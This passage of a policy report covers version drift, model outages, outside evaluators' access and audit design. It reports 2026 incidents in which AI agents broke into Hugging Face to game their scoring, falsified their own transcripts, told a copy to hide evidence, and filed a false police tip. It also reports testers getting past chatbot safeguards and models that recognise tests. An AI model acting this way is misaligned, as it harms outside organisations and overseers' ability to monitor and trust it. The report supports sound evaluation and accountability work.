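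The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, and two days later the fault affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. If the fault had struck requests independently, a customer who ran 100 test prompts a day in early August would have had a 45% chance of missing it on any given day. But follow-up requests tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers while others got none.

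Anthropic's first notices were less informative than its later account. Willison (2025) quoted one on September 9 that said the issue was resolved and had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. On September 12, Anthropic said in its status-page report, *Model output quality* (2025), that it saw no ongoing issues, four days before the routing fix had fully reached its own platform. The post-mortem on September 17 gave the 16% peak and the causes. Anthropic also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but outsiders cannot verify this without its internal records.

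### Fixed versions, notices and signed records

Customers can avoid some changes by using a fixed version, a dated model name that always refers to the same weights. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered names, but only five document a name that customers can fix in their software, and only two publish a central list showing which dated version each general name currently refers to. The provider can still change the filters, hidden instructions and servers around a fixed version, so using one would not have protected Sonnet 4's customers from misrouting.

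If the old version remains available, a customer can test an update before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes compatibility gates, automatic checks that block a new version until it meets the customer's standards for safety and performance. The agency could use its 1,000 old claims as test cases in such a gate, along with new examples of any kind of claim that had caused problems before.

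Providers could notify customers of changes so that they know when to retest. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring disclosure or a new evaluation when a model's capabilities change, when its measured behaviour drifts, or when the provider changes a component such as a filter. However, providers can only disclose changes they know about, and Anthropic took weeks to understand the faults in its service.

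Facchini recommends that every response carry a record of the model version that produced it. If the provider signed each record digitally, the agency could later prove which version the provider had named for a disputed letter. The record could also identify the hidden instructions and filters in use. A signature shows who issued the record and that nobody has altered it since, but a dishonest provider could sign a false one. Showing that the record matches the computation would require a cryptographic proof or a secure enclave.

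Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine developers published enough information for an outsider to trace an answer back to the safety evaluation of the model version that produced it.

### When the service stops

A fixed version of a model is available only while the provider keeps running it. *When the Model Retires* (2026) points out that companies can keep using an old software library after its maker abandons it, but when a provider shuts down a hosted model, every request to it fails. Anthropic retired all its Claude 3.x models between October 2025 and April 2026, with 60 to 114 days' notice. OpenAI has scheduled GPT-4, o1 and several other models for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice, and that they gave less notice than promised in both cases that could be checked.

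Users lost access to Claude Fable 5 without notice. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On June 12 the US government applied export controls to both, effective immediately, requiring Anthropic to deny access to foreign nationals inside or outside the United States. Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

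According to Anthropic, the order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says less capable models could do the same. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable 5 returned on July 1. By Anthropic's dates, customers were without the model for 19 days, longer than Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. When Anthropic announced the return, it had not yet restored access through outside cloud services and gave no date for doing so.

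The restored service also kept its name but behaved differently. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic disclosed these changes, but customers who had tested Fable 5 before June 12 still needed to test it again.

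If the benefits agency had depended on Fable 5, it would have had to produce about 6,300 letters without the model. It could prepare for such an interruption by testing a second provider's model and keeping enough trained staff to write the most urgent letters by hand. A second closed model from another American company might fall under a similar order, but an open-weight model already on the agency's servers would keep running even if its developer withdrew it.

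## What the incidents of 2026 show

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents in their training or testing had used other organisations' computer systems without permission. The victims did not need to be customers, so the benefits agency could have had an agent in its records system even if it had never bought access to a model. For three of these incidents, published dates show who recognised the problem first and how long it took for the public to be told.

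| Incident | When it happened | Who recognised it first | When the developer found its own part | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's part on July 21 |
| Non-public files opened on an Australian Medicare site | June 18 | OpenAI | Mid-August | September 24 |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police, one of several cases Anthropic reported | July 18 | Anthropic | Late September | October 9 |

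### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production systems. The company detected the attack through its own monitoring and recovered a great deal of evidence. Its later timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. But on July 16 Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the attack, or even whether it was closed or open-weight.

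Closed models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack records with commercial models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a victim's investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible either. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. Staff traced this to a cybersecurity test but saw no connection with Hugging Face.

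The link between OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face break-in emerged on July 20, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 26. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. It had also found the same outside account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its own evidence. OpenAI announced its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted.

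OpenAI had earlier evidence that something was wrong. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission and taking part in an improvised message board. On June 27 staff followed an alert to a test in which agents were using such a board, but let the test continue. On July 5 responders to a software server failure found that someone had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI later established that its agents had done this. The cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time.

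OpenAI now monitors models' written reasoning more widely, and says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI already knew the signs of this incident when it made that claim, so the claim does not show how well the system would detect an unfamiliar failure.

### What METR could check

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, a research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 of free computing credits, but took no payment.

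METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on two sets of internal logs. One is a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other is about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning (its chain of thought). From these logs, METR concluded that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

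OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps in this set, and OpenAI later provided a broader set of 1,196 that overlapped with the first. To check whether this was enough, METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many individual transcripts had small gaps.

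Some of the logs were also false, because agents had altered the record of what they did in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. METR found only small, obvious experiments of this kind but could not rule out better-hidden ones. A rule that requires a developer to keep logs therefore has to protect those logs from the developer's own models as well as from its staff.

METR's investigators had too much material to read, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which often made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. Nearly all the others had run on an internal research model, which METR could not query because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. METR also could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset.

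OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the terms. METR says it noted in the report any removal that was important to the conclusions. It also acknowledges that its wish to encourage developers to invite investigators in future affected some of its editorial decisions, but it stands by its findings.

The two reports give somewhat different reasons for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find the answers to their test online. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the automated scoring worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Nobody outside OpenAI can resolve this difference without the transcripts.

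METR did not verify OpenAI's technical report, which it had not seen before publication. It also did not study how the behaviour developed in training. OpenAI's review found that models increasingly probed systems outside their assigned task during one of the training runs behind the research model, but METR did not independently check that finding.

The damage is better documented. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026) reports in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that they accessed five datasets of customer content. These reports may still change. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI updated its public statement to report limited use of four accounts on other outside services.

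### The Medicare portal

On June 18 an OpenAI agent looking up figures on health spending opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site holds aggregate figures on health care use, and neither the government nor OpenAI has found evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

The government's systems did not detect the access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026). OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, during a review of earlier training and testing prompted by the Hugging Face break-in. It told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on September 10.

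OpenAI notified the agency 84 days after the event. It took about 58 days to find the access in its own records, and roughly another 26 to tell the agency. A rule requiring notice within three days of discovery would have cut the total to about 61 days. To shorten it further, OpenAI would have had to examine its logs sooner.

The warning then moved slowly through the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on reports in the Guardian and TechCrunch, says OpenAI sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. Staff read it on September 11. Services Australia told the national cybersecurity agency on September 15 and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22. Albanese made the incident public on September 24. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepted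 that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

OpenAI's records revealed the access, but outsiders still lack a full independent account of what the agent did. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports that the authorities say the agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says the agent accessed only aggregate statistics and internal file names. The agency's server records may show exactly what the agent read and wrote. The forensic investigation was still under way when the case became public.

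Reports also differ on whether the agent did anything improper on three other Australian government websites. Albanese said it might have affected them, but BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reported that officials described those contacts as authorised access to public information. The same article places the incident in a training exercise in one paragraph and an evaluation in another, while OpenAI called it an internal evaluation. The distinction affects what the developer should fix, because training can reinforce the behaviour if the model earns a reward for it, whereas an evaluation normally only measures what the model does. OpenAI's records could show which it was.

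### Anthropic's October report

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on outside systems, including US federal, state and local government websites. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic listed four types of behaviour, including running commands on other organisations' systems, submitting forms that the model should not have submitted, and getting around restrictions on certain public data.

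The best-documented case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had instructed Claude Haiku 4.5 to carry out example tasks on random web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model filled in the witness form and claimed to have seen someone who matched the description. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the police confirmed receiving the tip, dated July 18, and said they had marked it as spam. The spam label prevented a wasted investigation but did not show that the tip came from an AI developer's test.

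The article describes two other cases, both involving Claude Mythos 5. The model sent unauthorised requests to the server behind a government property map while trying to identify the place in a photograph. In a statistics exercise, it tried to get data from a state agency without paying the agency's fee.

Anthropic found the cases by reading transcripts of its tests, in a review it began in July after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. A White House unit said Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, so the false tip went unrecognised for about ten weeks and became public after 83 days. The unit also said AI companies must now notify affected parties of such incidents.

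Outsiders cannot verify much of the report. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations, some of which had asked it to. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but the public cannot ask unnamed organisations whether they agree. Philadelphia's police department is an exception because it made its own announcement.

### What tests of the public product would have missed

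Tests through the public interface would not have uncovered these events. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never intended for release, and only a few OpenAI staff used it, so no one could have tested it through ChatGPT. Customers could use the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI was testing it without the public service's filters and with fewer of its other safeguards.

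Those differences can greatly affect what a tester sees. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. If a model did this in 5% of laboratory runs, a tester would need about 60 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the public service reduced the rate to 0.05%, the tester would need about 6,000 runs. The reduction is OpenAI's own measurement. METR thought the missing filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions but did not test this.

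Investigators did not need the model weights to establish the main facts. METR reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack without them or query access to the model mainly responsible. OpenAI and Anthropic found the later cases by reviewing records of earlier activity. The incidents therefore support duties to keep such records and report findings from them more directly than they support a duty to test a released product.

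Keeping logs does not ensure that anyone reads them in time. OpenAI had records of the June access to the Medicare site and the earlier misconduct by its test agents, but it recognised their importance only after the Hugging Face break-in. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery gives a developer no reason to search its records quickly, and might even reward it for not looking.

Logs can also show what an agent did without explaining why training produced an agent that would do it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a broader inquiry that METR proposed in July. The inquiry would try to trace the misconduct to particular training runs and establish whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Tracing the misconduct requires training records, and studying other circumstances probably requires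 running the same model again, so the developer has to preserve the model as well as the logs.

Product tests could still find some of the tendencies behind these events. Anthropic sells Haiku 4.5 to customers, so an outside tester could connect it to a browser and see whether it submits false statements through forms on a practice website. This test would not have uncovered the July 18 tip, but it might have revealed the same fault in the product. Failures inside a laboratory also don't make it less important to test for jailbreaks or prompt injection, which affect models that people already use.

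### Why the cases give no rate

The public knows only about incidents that a victim or developer noticed and somebody then disclosed. The three disclosures are also not independent, because the Hugging Face case prompted both OpenAI's review, which found the Medicare access, and Anthropic's review of its own transcripts. Without the first discovery, the other two might have come much later or not at all.

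A model can breach an organisation without the organisation noticing. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six, the earliest in April, in which three models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents on July 24, on July 27 told the organisations it could reach, and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected the activity.

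Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, but this rate cannot be applied to other models or to ordinary use. The runs were cybersecurity tests in which the models were told to attack simulated targets and were mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic also ran them without the misuse filters and monitoring it uses for released models. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later, much larger search brought the number of such cases to four. All four occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so they may reflect faults in one set-up more than a general tendency of the models.

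A developer may also report few incidents because it has hardly looked. Suppose one company searches all its transcripts and finds ten incidents, while a second searches a random tenth of its own and finds two. The second company's full records would probably contain about 20, so it appears safer only because it searched less. A third company that searches nothing will have no incidents to report unless a victim traces one back to it. Jose and Thomas note that Google and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their agents accessed outside systems. The number of disclosures from each company is a poor measure of their relative safety unless the companies searched equally hard and reported the same kinds of event.

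Publication dates can mislead too. The incidents in these reports took place mainly between April and July, but the public learned of them between July and October. A count by month of disclosure would suggest a surge in the autumn, although much of the increase in disclosures came from companies searching old records.

The known delays may also be shorter than the typical delay, because they exclude incidents that nobody has found yet. Any incident from April that is still undiscovered has already stayed hidden longer than the Medicare access did. Known cases can establish that a kind of failure is possible and give a minimum for how many times it has happened, but they can't give its rate per thousand agents or per million tasks.

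To estimate how often incidents occur, investigators would need to apply the same definition of an incident to large random samples of transcripts from every developer. Finding none in 3,000 transcripts drawn at random from 481 million would still allow for as many as 481,000 incidents, by the rule of three. An automated search of all the transcripts could find far more incidents, but investigators would have to measure how many it missed.

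## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

Very few outside evaluators could draw a random sample of a developer's transcripts. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most of them had the same access as ordinary users in December 2025, and only a few had early or privileged access. When a developer does share non-public information, it usually does so under a one-off confidential contract. The developer can also influence the evaluation's timing and scope and what the evaluator publishes. Safety documents sometimes mention outside testers without naming them, so readers cannot ask the testers what they saw.

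The low scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that public documents do little to make up for outside evaluators' limited access. The index covers only public disclosure, so it doesn't measure how much a company shows an auditor in confidence.

### A week with the model

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into three parts: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer reveals about it, and how long the evaluation lasts. Too little time can make the other two much less useful, because an evaluator with five days cannot read and apply a thousand pages of internal test results.

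According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the UK AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, seven days before its release. Charnock and colleagues say in one place that the institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had less than a week, and in another that evaluators had one week. Either way, they had about five working days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories promise evaluators "appropriate" access, treats 20 working days as the minimum for most evaluations.

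Other published evaluation periods are also short. METR spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, spent eight days on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Evaluators can run their existing tests in that time and find obvious faults. Charnock and colleagues say evaluators usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed for technical reasons.

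A developer can give evaluators more time by sharing the model before it is finished. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of o3 received both early versions and the final candidates for release. But further training can change an early version, so evaluators have to repeat at least some tests on the final model.

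Evaluators also depend on what the developer tells them about its own tests. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This kind of check could alert an evaluator to a serious mistake, but it doesn't show how many tests the company ran or how well it designed them.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

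| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer reveals | Minimum time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, read its written reasoning, use versions from different stages of training or without training to refuse, switch the filters on and off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions, brief statements about internal tests, how the filters work and perform | 20 working days |
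| AL2 | Fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data, see output probabilities, change how it selects words, see how the filters respond | Settings and tool connections, a detailed description of internal test methods | 20 working days |
| AL3 | Examine activations and gradients, fine-tune it towards a goal of the evaluator's choice, test the filters separately | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 working days |

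They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They consider AL2 feasible for leading developers now. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the European code, with AL1 as "best practice". This is their own reading of the code, and it describes what evaluators should get more than what they do get. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluations did not reach even AL1 because the time allowed was short.

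*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes levels, but its four describe how much confidence an audit supports. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest the auditor could rule out any significant deception by it. The paper describes the top two levels as infeasible for now. It lists METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models among the first audits to reach the lowest level.

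Both papers call for deeper access, but they are not independent of each other. Stephen Casper co-wrote both and was also lead author of the paper arguing that black-box access is insufficient. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors on the staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such evaluations. These co-authors know the work well, but their organisations would benefit if developers commissioned more of it.

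### What different black-box testers find

Testers who can only send queries may still be testing very different things. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested the public versions of Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in spring 2026. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that investigators randomly assigned two services to a scenario about a bomb and two to an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators met some resistance from all four services, such as refusals or account suspensions, but got past these safeguards and obtained usable information from each service in less than 12 hours of testing.

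The GAO showed without the developers' help that someone could get past the safeguards. It agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare services. Its investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience to complete the plans, so the tests don't show how much the models contributed.

Only an evaluator who can switch off the filters can learn how much harm could follow if they failed. Suppose a model without filters gives dangerous help in 30% of attempts, and the filters stop 99% of those answers, so the public service gives dangerous help in only 0.3% of attempts. Evaluators could then correctly report that the model is dangerous without filters and that the public service is fairly safe.

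Tests with weaker safeguards can cause harm, as the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed. OpenAI has said it will review how it decides on outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, and how it isolates and monitors such tests.

### The dispute over queries

Casper and colleagues argue that query-only audits are unreliable at finding rare failures, and the earlier sampling arithmetic gives one reason why. They also point out that auditors with only query access cannot study the parts of a system separately. Suppose an auditor finds no letter in which the benefits agency's model reveals another claimant's details. The model may never produce such letters, or it may produce them regularly and a filter may catch them. If the provider later relaxes the filter, the audit gives little assurance that letters still keep claimants' details private.

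Their third objection is that query results can mislead. A model may recommend approval at the same rate for two groups and still use nationality in its reasoning, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The results also depend on which inputs the auditor chose. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's design without its weights, and the trained model to determine the minimum an auditor needs. Developers can use the same data or the same design and produce models that behave differently, so documents alone can't show how a particular model behaves. Cen and Alur conclude that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model.

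They compare this to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. The same crash test works on cars with different engines, and an auditor can likewise use one set of benefit claims to test models from several developers or a new model from the same developer. Queries also cost less than deeper inspection and expose fewer trade secrets.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions might suggest. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more than queries, which cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether it followed good practice. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful. They differ mainly on how often an auditor needs more than queries. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, partly because an audit meant to work for many systems cannot depend on the details of each one. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever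 the stakes call for closer scrutiny.

Experiments with planted flaws give each side some support. In AuditBench, the auditing agent did best with black-box tools. In the sandbagging game, fine-tuning restored the models' full performance after the auditors had failed to identify most of the sandbaggers by other means. The useful level of access depends on the flaw, which an auditor often doesn't know in advance.

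Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical test to work out how much evidence it needs. The auditor writes the requirement as a quantity g that must not be above zero. For the agency, g could be the model's serious error rate minus 1%. The auditor then presumes either that the model complies (g ≤ 0) or that it doesn't (g > 0), and abandons that presumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough.

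Suppose the supplier hands over 50 randomly chosen letters and none contains a serious error. An auditor who presumes compliance would pass the model, because nothing in the sample contradicts that presumption. An auditor who presumes non-compliance would fail it, because a model with an error rate of exactly 1% would still produce 50 clean letters about 60% of the time. The supplier would need about 300 clean letters to bring that probability down to the usual 5% standard.

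The auditor's presumption affects what the supplier wants to disclose. A supplier presumed compliant benefits from handing over as few letters as possible, while one presumed non-compliant has a reason to open its records. Neither presumption guarantees accurate or representative records, though, and a supplier that picks its 300 best letters would defeat the test.

### Whether the answers are typical

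Cen and Alur also claim that the results of a query-only audit are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. They contrast software with a company's hiring staff, who could hide their prejudices if they knew an auditor was watching. The contrast works for a fixed program that treats the auditor like everyone else, but not for a hosted service whose provider can recognise the auditor's account or questions. Such a provider could change its answers, and changing two was enough to pass the nationality audit in the earlier example. Cen and Alur themselves list protection against manipulation as a subject for further work.

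Even if the provider is honest, the model may also recognise that it is being tested. METR (2026) observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. OpenAI had also reported incidents in which a model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection. It considers this impossible to check with ordinary pre-release tests, since the evidence would be in the developer's internal systems.

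A covert test like the GAO's makes it harder for the provider to treat the auditor differently. But a covert tester has to work through the public filters, may lose accounts during the test, and cannot ask for internal test results. The model might still detect that a scenario is artificial.

Auditors can combine the two methods by running most of an audit openly and sending a random share of the same questions through ordinary customer accounts, like the canaries described earlier. Matching answers would suggest the provider gave the auditor no special treatment, although the model may have recognised the questions in both cases.

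### Tools that keep the weights with the developer

An evaluator with deeper access could do more damage, by accident or on purpose. Output probabilities can reveal a model's width, and Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the weights. Leaked notes on how to get around a filter would help attackers. An evaluator who works for several developers might also carry one company's methods to another without meaning to.

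Casper and colleagues' "de facto white-box" access reduces the risk of theft because the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets the evaluator run white-box tools remotely. An auditor could use it to run the earlier test of whether the agency's model detects a claimant's nationality. For a model with a width of 4,096, one layer's activations for a 1,000-token letter come to about 4 million numbers. The auditor doesn't need to download them because it can send its classifier to the developer's server, which applies it to the activations and returns a single score.

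This protects the weights, but the auditor has to trust that the server ran the classifier on the right model. It also requires the developer to build and maintain the tools. In July 2025, access varied widely between developers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). OpenAI let customers fine-tune models through an interface, Google and xAI had released the weights of less advanced models, and DeepSeek, Meta and Zhipu AI had released the weights of their leading models. Anthropic had recently given one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, employee-level access.

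A secure enclave can reduce how much the developer and the auditor need to trust each other. The developer loads an encrypted copy of the model into the enclave, a protected area of a processor, and the auditor adds encrypted test questions. The processor issues a signed fingerprint of the program it has loaded, which both sides check against the program they agreed on. The processor then runs the tests and releases only the agreed results. This keeps the weights hidden from the auditor and the questions hidden from the developer, who therefore cannot prepare answers to them.

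The fingerprint does not show that customers use the same model, unless the public service also runs in an enclave and issues its own fingerprints. Charnock and colleagues say that such tools must become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before evaluators can rely on them at scale. Current enclaves also require all the parties to be online at the same time.

Reviewing documents on site needs no new technology. Other industries already use supervised reading rooms, staff screening, temporary accounts, and logs of every file a visitor opens. These precautions take staff time, and a developer in a hurry to release a model may not have the people to spare. METR's six-day visit to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack gives a rough idea of the effort needed to examine a single incident.

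### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators who stay longer can follow a problem from one set of records to the next. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety decisions because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people, so METR will read the information in confidence and publish its conclusions.

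Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. The architecture could matter to a risk assessment, for instance if a new design let the model do more of its reasoning outside the text that monitors read.

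Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require certain kinds of redactions. METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. This is a significant concession, since Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators published because they feared leaking trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

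Anthropic is creating three tiers of outside evaluators, with more freedom in the higher tiers. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier so far.

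OpenAI has made agreements with four evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo will have access to some unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which the model earns rewards for successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train.

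Depending on the task, these evaluators can use model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Goodfire may have close to the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues had not yet seen in practice. But its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so the public may learn less from it than OpenAI does.

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Those inspectors work for an authority with legal powers, whereas Anthropic chose and invited METR. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, and METR has acknowledged that this hope affected some editorial decisions in its Hugging Face report. METR says its Anthropic report will describe the limits on its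 access, which will help readers judge what its conclusions cover.

### The interruption of British access

The AI Security Institute tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In September 2026 it became clear that this access could depend on a government that was not party to the agreements.

According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to the institute, the first time the institute had not tested an Anthropic model before release. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. He also said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

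On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until US authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, and a US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

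It is less clear how much testing the institute missed. Mint suggests that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request, but that model came out three weeks before the request became public, and the institute's letter doesn't mention a request. The US official said the policy applied to every new leading model, but the institute had tested Astra before release, perhaps because US authorities had already finished with it. British ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

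The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the US government had reversed its decision, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Bloomberg asked him how long the access would last, and he said Britain had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" when it relied on other countries' technology, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

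The reversal came too late to affect the release of any model that the institute had missed in September. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had already been on the market for almost three weeks, though the institute could still test them with or without the developers' help.

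## Legal duties that do not require seeing the weights

The UK institute could lose its early access to new models within weeks because developers had granted it voluntarily. Laws can oblige developers to cooperate, and most that did so by December 2026 required documents, test results, incident reports or compensation rather than the weights. The table lists the main measures apart from audits and consumer protection.

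| Type of duty | Measure | What it asks for | Date | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and testing | EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Technical records; tests of the most advanced models | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 | Binding |
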